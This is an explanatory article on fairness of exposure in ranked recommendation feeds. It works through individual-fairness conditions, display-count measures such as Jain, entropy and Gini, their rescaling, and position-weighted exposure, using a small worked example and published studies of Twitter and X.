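# Measuring equal exposure for similar items in ranked recommendation feeds

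## What equal exposure for similar items means

Recommender systems choose a few items to show each user, such as posts, songs, products or job adverts, from a catalogue too large to browse, and usually present them as a ranked list. A place on that list benefits the item's provider, the person or firm behind it. Researchers who study fairness in ranking therefore treat exposure, the attention an item receives, as a good that the system distributes. The simplest measure of exposure is how often the system displays the item. Under one standard for judging the distribution, similar items should receive similar exposure. This standard adapts a principle that computer scientists first stated for decisions about people, such as who sees which credit offer.

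### How a feed fills its slots

*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) describes the ordinary recommendation task in three steps. The system predicts each item's relevance, meaning how well it suits the user. It then sorts the items by predicted relevance and displays the first k. These items form a top-k list, and each of the k places in the list is called a slot. Because screens are small, k is usually between 1 and 20.

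Large feeds add steps before and after the sorting. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the code that X has released for its For You timeline. The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. A post that never enters this pool gets no score and no exposure from the ranking. Filters then drop posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like, a reply or a repost, and the post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. Multipliers can then change the score. With the code's default settings, a reply from an account the user does not follow keeps 56.25% of its score.

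The release that Bekavac and Mayer audited leaves out the weights that X uses in production. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) lists weights that X published for its 2023 system, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example with two posts about the same event, the model predicts that a user has a 2% chance of replying to the first post, a 5% chance of retweeting it and a 20% chance of liking it. For the second post, the chances are 1%, 5% and 30%. On these three reactions alone, the first post scores 0.42 and the second 0.335, so the first ranks higher. Li and Gao report that in August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. With that one change, both posts score 0.25. The order of the two posts therefore depends on the weights the company chooses as well as on what readers are likely to do.

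Sorting also turns small differences in score into large differences in exposure. When two posts compete for one remaining slot, the higher-scoring post gets it and the other gets nothing, however close their scores. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (2022) points out that ordinary recommenders sort by estimated relevance to each user without regard to what other users have seen. A post with a slight edge among many like-minded users can therefore win the slot every time.

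A system with m users and k slots per user has k × m slots to share among n items. *P-MMF* (2023), a method for sharing exposure among providers, uses a toy example of two users with three slots each. One provider gets two of the six slots and the other gets four, and neither can gain a slot unless the other loses one. If there are more items than slots, some items get no exposure. A provider can also get none when there are enough slots overall. In an example from *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022), k + 1 providers are candidates only for one user's list. That list has k slots, so one provider gets no exposure, even if the system chooses at random.

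Providers gain different things from a slot on different platforms. Rampisela's examples include a song whose plays count towards the artist's royalties and a product that a shopper goes on to buy. On a recruitment platform the items are applicants, and a system that ranks two people with similar qualifications far apart lowers one person's chance of a job. Rank matters as well as presence because users tend to look more at higher places, which is called position bias. The effects can build up over time. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, argue that providers of niche content who get little exposure also get little positive feedback and tend to leave, which narrows what the platform can offer. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) likewise links concentrated exposure to poorer chances of growth for new providers. Showing an item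 to someone with no interest in it gains its provider little, so some researchers tie an item's claim to exposure to its relevance.

### A five-item feed

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Four users have two slots each, and the catalogue holds five items, A to E. Items A, B and E are reports of the same event. C and D each cover a different subject. The system produces these lists:

| User | First slot | Second slot |
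|---|---|---|
| u1 | A | C |
| u2 | A | C |
| u3 | A | D |
| u4 | B | A |

Counting displays across the eight slots gives:

| Item | Subject | Displays |
|---|---|---|
| A | the event | 4 |
| B | the event | 1 |
| C | another subject | 2 |
| D | another subject | 1 |
| E | the event | 0 |

A reaches every user, the most any item can do here because no list repeats an item, while E reaches none. Each list may look sensible to the user who receives it, but a user who sees only one list can't tell that E is missing from all four.

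### Treating similar individuals similarly

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea behind the standard to the maxim "treat like cases alike", which Aristotle took from Plato. The modern version, individual fairness, comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which focuses on decisions about people. One of its cases was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments. A bank used these segments to decide which credit card to offer each visitor.

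Dwork and colleagues start from a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which expresses how much they differ for the task at hand. For credit offers it might reflect creditworthiness. The system M assigns each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes, and a second distance, D, expresses how far apart two such sets lie. The system is fair to individuals if, for every pair of people x and y,

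D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Suppose each person either sees the better offer or doesn't, and let D be the difference between two people's chances of seeing it. If the distance between the two people is 0.1, their chances may be 0.60 and 0.52, but chances of 0.60 and 0.45 would break the rule because the difference of 0.15 exceeds the distance.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. In its general form, the difference in treatment may not exceed a constant, L, times the distance between the individuals. Dwork and colleagues in effect set L to 1, so the scale of the distance measure determines how much treatment may differ. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the condition as a rather strong form of continuity, since it not only rules out sudden jumps in treatment but also limits how steeply treatment may change.

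Applying the condition to a feed reverses the roles. For the advertising network, the person was the individual and the advert was the treatment. In a feed the item is the individual, and its treatment is the exposure it receives:

|exposure(i) − exposure(j)| ≤ L × d(i, j).

Exposure is counted in displays, so the constant L is the largest difference in displays allowed per unit of distance between two items. If L is 10, two items at distance 0.1 may differ by at most one display, and two identical items must receive the same number.

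That last demand is often impossible to meet. In the example, the event fills five slots, and five displays do not divide evenly among A, B and E. The system can do no better than two, two and one without changing how often C and D appear. The solution is to add a small allowance to the condition. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) does this for classifiers, letting treatment differ by the distance plus a small constant. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Providing Item-side Individual Fairness for Deep Recommender Systems*, applied the principle to recommended items as (α, β)-fairness, which sets two limits. The similarity threshold α is the largest distance at which two items still count as similar, and the tolerance β is the largest difference in exposure allowed between them.

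The condition compares probabilities, but a feed that simply sorts by score either shows an item to a given user or doesn't. When two near-identical items fall on either side of the cut-off, one has probability 1 of appearing in that user's list and the other has probability 0. This gap violates the condition, which allows only a small difference in probability between items that are a small distance apart. Exposure measurements usually avoid the problem by adding up displays over many users or rankings, where the difference between nearly tied items can even out.

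The condition only sets an upper limit on differences in treatment. Dwork and colleagues note that a system that treats everyone identically always satisfies it. For very dissimilar individuals the limit is loose, and it doesn't determine which of them should be treated better. Dwork and colleagues leave that to whoever runs the system, who may pursue any goal within the limit. For a feed, the goal would ordinarily be relevance.

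The measure therefore depends almost entirely on how the distance between items is defined. Dwork and colleagues consider justifying the distance one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) raises the same difficulty and adds that two cases may count as similar in one context but not in another. For feed items, researchers have often computed the distance from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent items. This is convenient but falls far short of the public standard Dwork and colleagues wanted.

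### Group fairness and equal exposure for every item

Measures of group fairness compare the total or average exposure of groups, such as items from small and large providers, and can miss differences inside a group. If the five items are grouped by subject, A, B and E form one group and C and D the other. The first group has five displays for three items and the second has three displays for two, so the averages are about 1.7 and 1.5. These averages are close, although the three reports of the event have 4, 1 and 0 displays.

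Dwork and colleagues made the same objection about people. A firm can interview enough minority candidates to match the required proportions without trying to choose the strongest of them. Conversely, a system that shows better loans to people with higher credit scores may treat similar individuals alike and still give worse deals, on average, to a group whose members mostly have low scores. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees equal group outcomes only when the two groups are close together under the chosen distance. A feed can meet one standard and fail the other, so it may need checking against both.

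A stricter standard requires equal exposure for every item, similar or not. Any feed that meets it exactly also treats similar items equally, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose the system showed C to all four users and used the remaining four slots to show A, B, D and E once each. The three reports of the event would each be shown once, which satisfies the standard for similar items, but C would be shown four times. The stricter standard would count this as unfair. The standard for similar items allows it if C is different enough from the others, so a subject that interests everybody can get more exposure. This seems more reasonable for a feed that is supposed to serve its users.

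The two demands are easy to confuse because much of the literature calls both "individual fairness". Wang, Ma and colleagues use the term for any fairness at the level of individuals. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, explain it through similarity: an unfair system gives high exposure to only one of two items with similar features. Yet most measures of individual fairness ignore similarity, as Rampisela's thesis observes, and score how exposure is spread over the whole catalogue. According to the thesis, one reason is that researchers have not agreed on how to measure similarity, and the right measure often depends on the task.

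### The three parts of a measure

A measure of equal exposure for similar items needs an exposure figure for each item, a way to decide which items are similar, and a rule for comparing their figures. In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight measures based on exposure but not relevance, and found one that follows the Lipschitz idea that similar items should get similar exposure. It counts how often each item is displayed, treats two items as similar when their embeddings lie within a set distance, and applies a penalty when the difference between their counts, divided by the larger count, exceeds a set tolerance. Without the similarity criterion, it would test for equal exposure across all items. The comparison rule is needed to turn the separate exposure figures into an assessment of fairness.

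The exposure measure, the similarity judgement and the rule for comparing exposure are separate choices, and each can change the result for the same eight slots. A plain count gives A four displays, but one of them is in second place, below B, so giving lower slots less weight narrows A's lead. Someone who compares events will group A, B and E together, while someone who compares wording or tone might find that B has little in common with the other two. B and E differ by only one display, the smallest gap a count can register, but the proportional gap is as large as possible because B has some exposure and E has none.

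## Counting how often each item is displayed

An item's display count is the number of users whose top-k list contains it. The five-item feed has counts of 4, 1, 2, 1 and 0, and judging the feed as a whole requires combining them into one number. In their 2023 review, Rampisela and colleagues examined five measures that do this: coverage, the Fraction of Satisfied Items, the Jain index, entropy and the Gini index. The Jain index comes from computer networking and the Gini index from the economics of income. All five measures nominally range from 0 to 1, but they can give very different values for the same feed.

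In the formulas below, xᵢ is the display count of item i and n is the number of items. The counts add up to k × m, the total number of slots, which is eight in the example.

### Five measures of one feed

Coverage, also called Qualification Fairness, is the share of items that appear in at least one list:

coverage = (number of items with xᵢ ≥ 1) / n.

Four of the five items appear, so coverage is 0.8.

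The Fraction of Satisfied Items replaces the single display with an equal share of the slots. That share is km/n, but slots rarely divide evenly among items, so the measure rounds it down:

satisfied items = (number of items with xᵢ ≥ km/n, rounded down) / n.

Dividing eight slots equally among five items gives 1.6 displays each, which rounds down to 1. Items A to D are each displayed at least once and E is not, so the score is again 0.8. This score matches coverage only because the rounded share is one display. With 20 users, the rounded share would be eight displays, and an item displayed seven times would count towards coverage but not as satisfied.

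The Jain index uses the size of every count:

Jain = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n × Σ xᵢ²).

The squared counts are 16, 1, 4, 1 and 0, which sum to 22, so the index is 64 / (5 × 22), or 0.58. If some items split all the displays equally and the rest get none, the index equals the fraction of items displayed. A score of 0.58 therefore means the displays are about as concentrated as if 2.9 of the five items shared them equally. The fraction of items actually displayed here is higher, at 0.8. Rampisela's thesis corrects an example in the 2023 paper where the two measures also differ. Three users with three slots each see six of ten items between them, but one item appears three times and another twice, so the index is 0.48, not 0.6.

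Entropy starts from each item's share of all displays, pᵢ = xᵢ / km:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ.

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, and taking logarithms to base n, the number of items, makes that maximum 1. In the example, the shares are 1/2, 1/8, 1/4, 1/8 and 0. In base 2, the four displayed items contribute 0.5, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.375, which total 1.75. Dividing by log₂ 5, about 2.32, converts this to base 5 and gives 0.75.

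The Gini index runs in the opposite direction, with 0 for perfect equality and higher scores for more inequality. One way to compute it is to add up the gaps between all pairs of items:

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n × Σ xᵢ).

The five items make ten pairs, whose gaps add up to 18, and 18 / (5 × 8) = 0.45. A variant gives more weight to displays in higher slots.

All of these figures depend on which items belong in the catalogue. Rampisela and colleagues note that some researchers compare all the items in a dataset and others only those that the system recommended. Leaving out E, which no user saw, changes every score:

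| Measure | Fairer when | All five items | Only the four displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | higher | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Satisfied items | higher | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Jain | higher | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Entropy | higher | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Gini | lower | 0.45 | 0.31 |

Four of the scores improve although no user's list has changed. The Fraction of Satisfied Items gets worse because the equal share rises to two displays, which B and D don't reach. Dropping the unseen items removes the worst-treated ones from the comparison, so it is hard to justify when measuring who gets exposure. An outside auditor may have no choice, though, because they can't see which items the feed left out.

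### Scores that no feed can reach

The Jain index uses a scale from 0 to 1, but the five-item feed could never score 0 or 1, so its score of 0.58 may not be as middling as it looks. Rampisela and colleagues call the fault of having unreachable ends of the scale non-realisability, and found it in every measure they reviewed.

A list does not repeat an item, which limits how unequal the counts can be. They are most unequal when every user gets the same k items. In the example, this gives counts of 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, with a Jain index of 0.4 and a Gini index of 0.6. Perfect equality may also be impossible, because the slots may not divide evenly among the items. The most equal way to split eight displays among five items is 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which has a Jain index of 0.91. There may also be fewer slots than items. The review's Lastfm dataset, drawn from a music service, has 1,859 users and 2,823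 items, so a system with one slot per user could cover at most 66% of the catalogue.

A developer who doesn't know these limits may keep trying to improve a feed that is already as even as it can be. On a poster about the review, Rampisela and colleagues call this an "illusion that fairness can still be improved".

Their correction rescales each score between the worst and best values that the given numbers of users, slots and items allow:

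rescaled score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

For the Gini index the lowest possible value is the fairest, so 0 still means the most equal feed. Applied to the example, the correction gives:

| Measure | Score | Unfairest possible | Fairest possible | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Satisfied items | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
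| Jain | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Entropy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Gini | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

Rescaling fixes the ends of each scale but does not make the measures agree in between. By coverage, this feed is two-thirds of the way from the least fair outcome to the fairest. It is one-third of the way by the Gini index and about one-third by the Jain index.

The correction matters most when the catalogue is small. For several of the measures, the worst possible score differs from its nominal value by k/n. This difference is 0.4 in the example but less than 0.004 for Lastfm, with ten slots and 2,823 items. Rampisela and colleagues mention that insurance recommenders may have few products to choose from. If k equals n, every list contains every item, so the best and worst cases coincide and the formula would divide by zero.

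The rescaling also assumes that the system may show any item to any user. Offline tests usually exclude items a user has already chosen, so a recommender that would otherwise show everyone the same list has to replace some items for some users, and its rescaled coverage stays slightly above 0.

The poster recommends using the original measures to compare sets of recommendations, and the rescaled ones to judge how close a set comes to the fairest case. Comparing sets with the original measures is safe only if the number of slots per user is the same. On Lastfm, the most even distribution possible has a Jain index of 0.994 with three slots per user and 0.981 with five, so the longer lists would look less fair even though both distributions are as even as possible.

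### Repeats, zeros and scarce slots

The other faults affect one measure each. Coverage does not depend on how many times each displayed item appears. If the eight slots went to A, B, C and D twice each, A would lose half its displays and B and D would double theirs, but coverage would still be 0.8. The Jain index would rise from 0.58 to 0.8. Rampisela and colleagues suggest the Jain index as a substitute for this reason. In their example, three users have two slots each and the catalogue has five items. Coverage is 0.6 whether three items are displayed 2, 2 and 2 times or 3, 2 and 1 times. The Jain index is 0.6 for the even split and 0.51 for the uneven one, though the 2023 paper swaps these two values.

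Ignoring repeated displays is a defect only for some purposes. A platform that wants to know what share of its items users ever see should use coverage, and Rampisela and colleagues accept that use of the original score, as long as it is reported with the best achievable score.

The entropy formula fails when an item is never displayed. The item's share is 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, so a program that applies the formula literally returns an error. In the review's experiments, every recommender on every dataset left some items out, so the original formula never produced a number. Summing only over the displayed items, as in the calculation above, fixes this. It has the same effect as the usual information theory convention of counting 0 × log 0 as 0.

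The Fraction of Satisfied Items is misleading when there are fewer slots than items. Suppose the example had only its first two users, who both see the same list, A and C. There would be four slots for five items, and the equal share of 0.8 would round down to 0. Every item has at least zero displays, so every item would count as satisfied and the score would be a perfect 1, even though three items are never shown. Rampisela and colleagues found no way to correct this without turning the measure into a different one. They advise using another measure when there are fewer slots than items, as happens with some very large catalogues.

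### Seven recommenders on six datasets

To see how the measures behave on real data, Rampisela and colleagues trained seven recommenders on six public datasets: Lastfm, MovieLens film ratings, a set of book ratings and three sets of Amazon product ratings. They removed users and items with fewer than five interactions, trained on 80% of the remaining data, and kept 10% each for tuning and testing. Each recommender produced ten items for every user. The simplest recommended the most popular items to everybody, and the others ranged from older methods based on similar items to neural networks such as MultiVAE.

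Lastfm's 1,859 users had 18,590 slots between them, an average of 6.6 per item. These are the scores for five of the seven recommenders, with entropy in its rescaled form because the original could not be computed:

| Recommender | Jain | Coverage | Satisfied items | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.995 |
| ItemKNN | 0.051 | 0.433 | 0.137 | 0.595 | 0.908 |
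| BPR | 0.081 | 0.428 | 0.172 | 0.656 | 0.885 |
| NGCF | 0.087 | 0.399 | 0.179 | 0.661 | 0.885 |
| MultiVAE | 0.134 | 0.683 | 0.231 | 0.763 | 0.781 |

MultiVAE had the most even exposure of the seven on all of these measures, and its relevance scores were close to the best. Its coverage of 0.68 suggests a moderately fair system, while its Jain index of 0.13 and Gini index of 0.78 suggest a very unequal one, because the measures capture different things. MultiVAE displayed 1,929 of the 2,823 items at least once, but only about 650 reached the rounded equal share of six displays, and its displays were as concentrated as if about 380 items had split them evenly. Reporting only one of these numbers, without saying what it counts, can make the same system look good or bad.

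The measures agreed much better on the order of the recommenders. Rampisela and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put the recommenders in the same order and −1 when they reverse it. Excluding VoCD, which compares pairs of similar items, τ between the fairness measures ranged from 0.71 to 1 on Lastfm and from 0.81 to 1 on MovieLens. Seven recommenders make 21 pairs, and a τ of 0.71 means that two measures order 18 of them the same way.

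Coverage and the Jain index disagree on the other three pairs on Lastfm, which are the pairs formed by ItemKNN, BPR and NGCF. ItemKNN displays slightly more of the catalogue than the other two but concentrates its displays more heavily. So almost any of these measures will do for choosing between very different systems, but the choice of measure can change which of two similar systems scores better. Seven models are also a small sample. When Rampisela and colleagues applied the two strictest corrections for running many statistical tests, none of the correlations remained significant on any dataset.

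An artificial test explains much of why the scores diverge. Each of its 1,000 users had ten slots, filled from 10,000 items, so a perfectly even feed would show each item once. All users started with the same ten items, which were then replaced step by step, from the bottom of the lists up, with items that nobody had seen. Coverage, entropy and the Fraction of Satisfied Items rose in proportion to the replacements. After nine of the ten slots had changed, all three were about 0.9, while the Jain index was still about 0.01.

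At that stage one item appeared in all 1,000 lists and 9,000 others appeared once each. Squaring the counts gives 1,000,000 for that item and 9,000 for all the others combined, so that item alone keeps the index low. The Gini index, which uses the differences between counts without squaring them, is about 0.19 for the same lists, which is fairly equal. Whether one item shown in every list makes a feed unfair is a matter of judgement, and researchers make that judgement when they choose a measure, perhaps without meaning to.

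Rampisela and colleagues also scored parts of the same lists separately. For BPR on Lastfm, the Gini index and its position-weighted variant were between 0.91 and 0.92 for the first five slots and between 0.87 and 0.88 for slots five to nine. The top slots went to a narrower set of items than the lower ones, which a combined count over all ten slots would not show.

### Counts from live platforms

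Datasets like these record what a model would recommend, while a platform's own logs record what users had on their screens. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked for Twitter, used the company's logs from August 2021 in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. They counted an impression whenever at least half of a post was visible for at least half a second. They then added up the impressions of each author's posts that month, for more than 100 million authors, and did the same for likes, replies and other reactions.

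Attention was extremely concentrated, with a Gini index above 0.95 for impressions and for every kind of reaction. In each case, the top 1% of authors received more than 70% of the total. These provider-level figures combine all of an author's posts, so part of the inequality may come from some authors posting far more than others. The data left out authors with no followers and authors whose posts Twitter had not selected for any timeline, who correspond to item E.

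Lazovich and colleagues next split the impressions by how the post reached the reader. Impressions were distributed most equally for posts from accounts the reader followed. They were more skewed for suggested posts from accounts the reader did not follow, particularly among authors with few followers. This is probably because an author's reach among followers grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas each new follower can also help the author's posts reach that person's own followers. Among authors with the most followers, inequality was about the same for both routes.

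Lazovich and colleagues also compared the measures. They preferred the share held by the top 1% to the Gini index, partly because the share is easy to understand, while a change of a few hundredths in the Gini index is hard to interpret. Ratios between the top and bottom fifths were unusable for most types of reaction because the bottom fifth received none.

Pecile, Di Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Structural Inequality of Online Interactions Across Platforms*, also point out that the Gini index barely separates one very unequal distribution from another, because it is always close to 1 when a few accounts hold almost everything. To compress the largest values, they took the logarithm of each count plus one before computing the index. On the five-item feed, this would lower the index from 0.45 to 0.35. With this version, they found that inequality in likes, comments and posts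 stayed broadly stable over time within each of X, YouTube and Gab. They used each account's median reactions per post, so posting more often brought no automatic advantage. These results cannot stand in for display counts, because a reaction requires a reader to act.

Twitter's figures predate Elon Musk's takeover and the changes that followed. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) measured X's For You timeline from outside the company. They ran 120 test accounts from early October to mid-November 2024, around the US presidential election, and collected 9.79 million posts. The accounts formed four groups of thirty, which followed left-leaning media and politicians, right-leaning ones, a balanced selection, or nobody. In all four groups, a few popular accounts received a disproportionate share of the exposure, and the right-leaning test accounts had the most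 unequal timelines.

A Gini index from this audit is not comparable with Twitter's 0.95. Ye and colleagues computed it separately for each test account's timeline, gave higher positions more weight, and could include only authors who appeared there. Leaving out authors with no exposure lowers the index, as leaving out E did in the five-item feed. The audit does show that exposure was concentrated in individual timelines as well as in platform-wide totals.

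None of these studies can establish how much of the inequality the ranking algorithm caused. A simulation in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Its 1,000 users differed only in their place in a follower network, and they reacted to posts picked at random from their feeds. Popularity ranking still concentrated displays on a small set of posts, because posts that happened to get early reactions were shown more and so got more reactions. Recommending what similar users had liked kept nearly all posts, and every creator, in circulation.

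When popularity ranking favoured followed accounts, more posts were displayed, but exposure shifted towards creators who already had many connections. Coverage of posts can therefore rise while equality among creators falls. Morini and colleagues warn against attributing inequality on a real platform to its recommender alone. That caution applies to Twitter's 0.95, although the simulation is too simplified to show how much of that figure is due to the follower network.

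### Every item compared with every other

All five measures depend only on the set of counts, not on which item has which count. If the five-item feed showed C to all four users and filled the other four slots with A twice, B once and E once, the counts would again be 4, 2, 1, 1 and 0. The Jain index would still be 0.58, coverage 0.8, entropy 0.75, the Gini index 0.45 and the share of satisfied items 0.8.

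The two feeds differ greatly in how well they give similar items similar exposure. The three reports of the same event had 4, 1 and 0 displays in the original feed and have 2, 1 and 1 in the rearranged one, which is as even as four displays can be among three items. Item D now has no displays, and no other item covers its subject. In the Gini calculation, the gaps between all ten pairs of items add up to 18 in both feeds. The three pairs of event reports account for 8 of the 18 in the original feed and 2 in the rearranged one, but the index gives their gaps the same weight as a gap between two items with nothing in common.

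## Weighing displays by position and quality

Counting displays gives every position equal value. In the five-item feed, B and D have one display each, but B is at the top of u4's list and D is second on u3's. Because of position bias, a user is more likely to look at B than at D. Researchers therefore weight each display by the probability that a user looks at its position, and an item's exposure is the sum of these weights. The weights can come from click data or a standard formula, and the choice can change which of two feeds looks fairer.

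### Estimating position bias from clicks

Clicks alone do not reveal how many users looked at a slot. Most methods start from the examination hypothesis: users click an item only if they both look at it and find it relevant. The position-based click model adds the assumption that looking depends only on the position:

P(click) = P(looks at the position) × P(finds the item relevant).

Suppose users click the item in first place 12% of the time and the item in second place 3% of the time. Fewer users may have looked at second place, or the item there may have been less relevant. These explanations are hard to separate using clicks from ordinary rankings because the system tries to put the most relevant items first.

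Randomly swapping items separates the effect of position from the effect of relevance. The system shows the same item in first place to some users and in second place to others. The item's relevance is the same on average for both groups, so it cancels out when an analyst divides one click rate by the other. If 12% click the item in first place and 6% in second, users look at second place half as often. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes a large consumer marketplace that randomly swapped pairs of results. The company used the estimates to improve its ranking and to forecast how ranking changes would affect the number of contacts.

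Swaps give some users a list that the system scores lower. *Ranker-agnostic Contextual Position Bias Estimation* (2021) also describes methods that need only ordinary logs. An analyst can fit a click model by guessing how often users look at each position, working out how relevant the items must then be, and revising each estimate in turn until both stop changing. This requires a model of relevance, and errors in that model can distort the position estimates.

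Comparing several rankers avoids most of that modelling. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (2018) notes that platforms often test several ranking models at once or replace them frequently. If one model puts an item third and another puts it fifth, the effect is like deliberately swapping the item between those positions. This works only if the choice of model does not depend on what the user is looking for. Random assignment in an A/B test guarantees this, but an analyst who compares successive models must assume that users and their requests changed little between them.

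These methods usually produce one curve for an average user, which can be wrong for a particular search. In an example from *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the average user looks at second place with probability 0.4, but the only person who makes a particular search looks at it with probability 0.5. For that search, the average curve understates the second result's exposure by a fifth. It also overstates the result's relevance by a quarter, because the method divides clicks by the probability of looking.

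Niu and colleagues add that the error arises only when people who browse differently also search for different things. Feeds probably have the same problem. An average curve suits items with a broad audience but may be wrong for an item the system shows mainly to patient users.

### Formulas for the weight of a slot

Many fairness studies skip the estimation and use an examination function, a formula that assigns each position a probability of being seen. The table gives the weights from five common functions for a list of ten, where r is the position and k is the length of the list:

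| Function | Formula | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 5 | Slot 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear | (k + 1 − r) / k | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Logarithmic | 1 / log₂(r + 1) | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.8 | γ^(r − 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 1/rank | 1 / r | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

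The uniform function gives the plain display count. The logarithmic function comes from NDCG, a standard score from 0 to 1 for how well a ranking puts relevant items first. One variant of the linear function stretches the scale so that the last slot has a weight of 0, so an item in that slot counts as not displayed.

The geometric function assumes that after each item the user goes on to the next with a fixed probability, γ, called patience. In an endless list, the user views 1 / (1 − γ) items on average, which is two if γ is 0.5, five if it is 0.8 and ten if it is 0.9. Researchers have used all three values, so two studies with the same function can make very different assumptions about how many items users view.

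Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, write that, of the functions they used, 1/rank generally discounts lower positions the most and the logarithmic function the least. But the geometric function can discount them less than the logarithmic function. With γ at 0.8, it gives positions 2 to 5 more weight than the logarithmic function and positions 6 to 10 less. With γ at 0.9, it gives more weight to every position from 2 to 10.

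All of these functions give a slot the same weight whatever items surround it. In cascade models, a lower item's exposure depends on the items above it, because the user works down the list and may stop after finding something satisfying. Suppose u1 stops if A satisfies them and otherwise moves on to C with probability 0.8. If A has a 10% chance of satisfying u1, the probability that u1 sees C is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If A has a 70% chance, it is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24.

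C loses two-thirds of its exposure in this case, although its slot and content have not changed. One measure in the 2024 review by Rampisela and colleagues uses a cascade model. With yes-or-no relevance labels, it gives any item below the first relevant one no chance of a click. A cascade may be more realistic than a fixed weight, but an auditor who uses one needs to know both where each item appeared and how satisfying it was.

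### The five-item feed with weighted slots

With logarithmic weights, a first slot is worth 1 and a second slot 0.63. A comes first three times and second once, so its exposure is 3 + 0.63, or 3.63. The whole feed becomes:

| Item | Displays | Logarithmic exposure | 1/rank exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

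B and D have equal display counts, but B has 59% more exposure than D under logarithmic weights. C has twice as many displays as B, but its lead shrinks to 26% under logarithmic weights and disappears under 1/rank weights. If the last slot had a weight of 0, C and D would have no exposure, the same as E, which nobody saw.

The position-weighted Gini index replaces display counts in the Gini formula with logarithmic exposure. For these lists it is 0.48, compared with 0.45 for the plain index, because A holds three of the four top slots. Weighting also makes perfect equality harder to reach. In their 2023 review, Rampisela and colleagues give an example with three items and two users, each with three slots. Every user sees every item, so the counts are equal, but the two first places can't be shared equally among three items, so the weighted index can't fall below 0.037.

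Two other ways of filling the eight slots show how the choice of curve can change a verdict. In an "A-first" feed, every user sees A first, and B, C, D and E take one second slot each. In an "A-second" feed, every user sees A second. C has two of the first slots, B and D have one each, and E never appears. The Gini index, where lower is fairer, gives these results:

| Function | Weight of second slot | A-first feed | A-second feed |
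|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Logarithmic | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 1/rank | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The A-first feed displays more of the catalogue but gives A all the best slots. It looks fairer if the second slot is worth more than 70% of the first, and less fair if it is worth less. The geometric and logarithmic functions, both common choices, give the second slot values on opposite sides of this threshold.

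Real recommenders may not differ in this way. On the two datasets that Rampisela and colleagues examined most closely, Lastfm and MovieLens, the plain and weighted indices put all seven recommenders in the same order. Weighting raised every score slightly, for example from 0.78 to 0.79 for MultiVAE on Lastfm.

### Distance from random exposure

The measures AI-D and II-D compare an item's exposure with what it would get if the system shuffled the whole catalogue at random for each user. They derive from a framework in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) and use the geometric function. In the five-item example, with γ at 0.8, each user's two slots are worth 1.8 in total, so random shuffling would give each item an average exposure of 1.8 / 5, or 0.36, per user.

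AI-D, short for all-users-to-individual-item disparity, first averages each item's exposure over all users:

AI-D = average over items of (item's average exposure − random exposure)².

In the original feed, A's average exposure is 3.8 / 4, or 0.95, which is 0.59 above the random level. The averages for B, C, D and E are 0.25, 0.40, 0.20 and 0. The AI-D is the mean of the five squared differences from the random level, which is 0.103.

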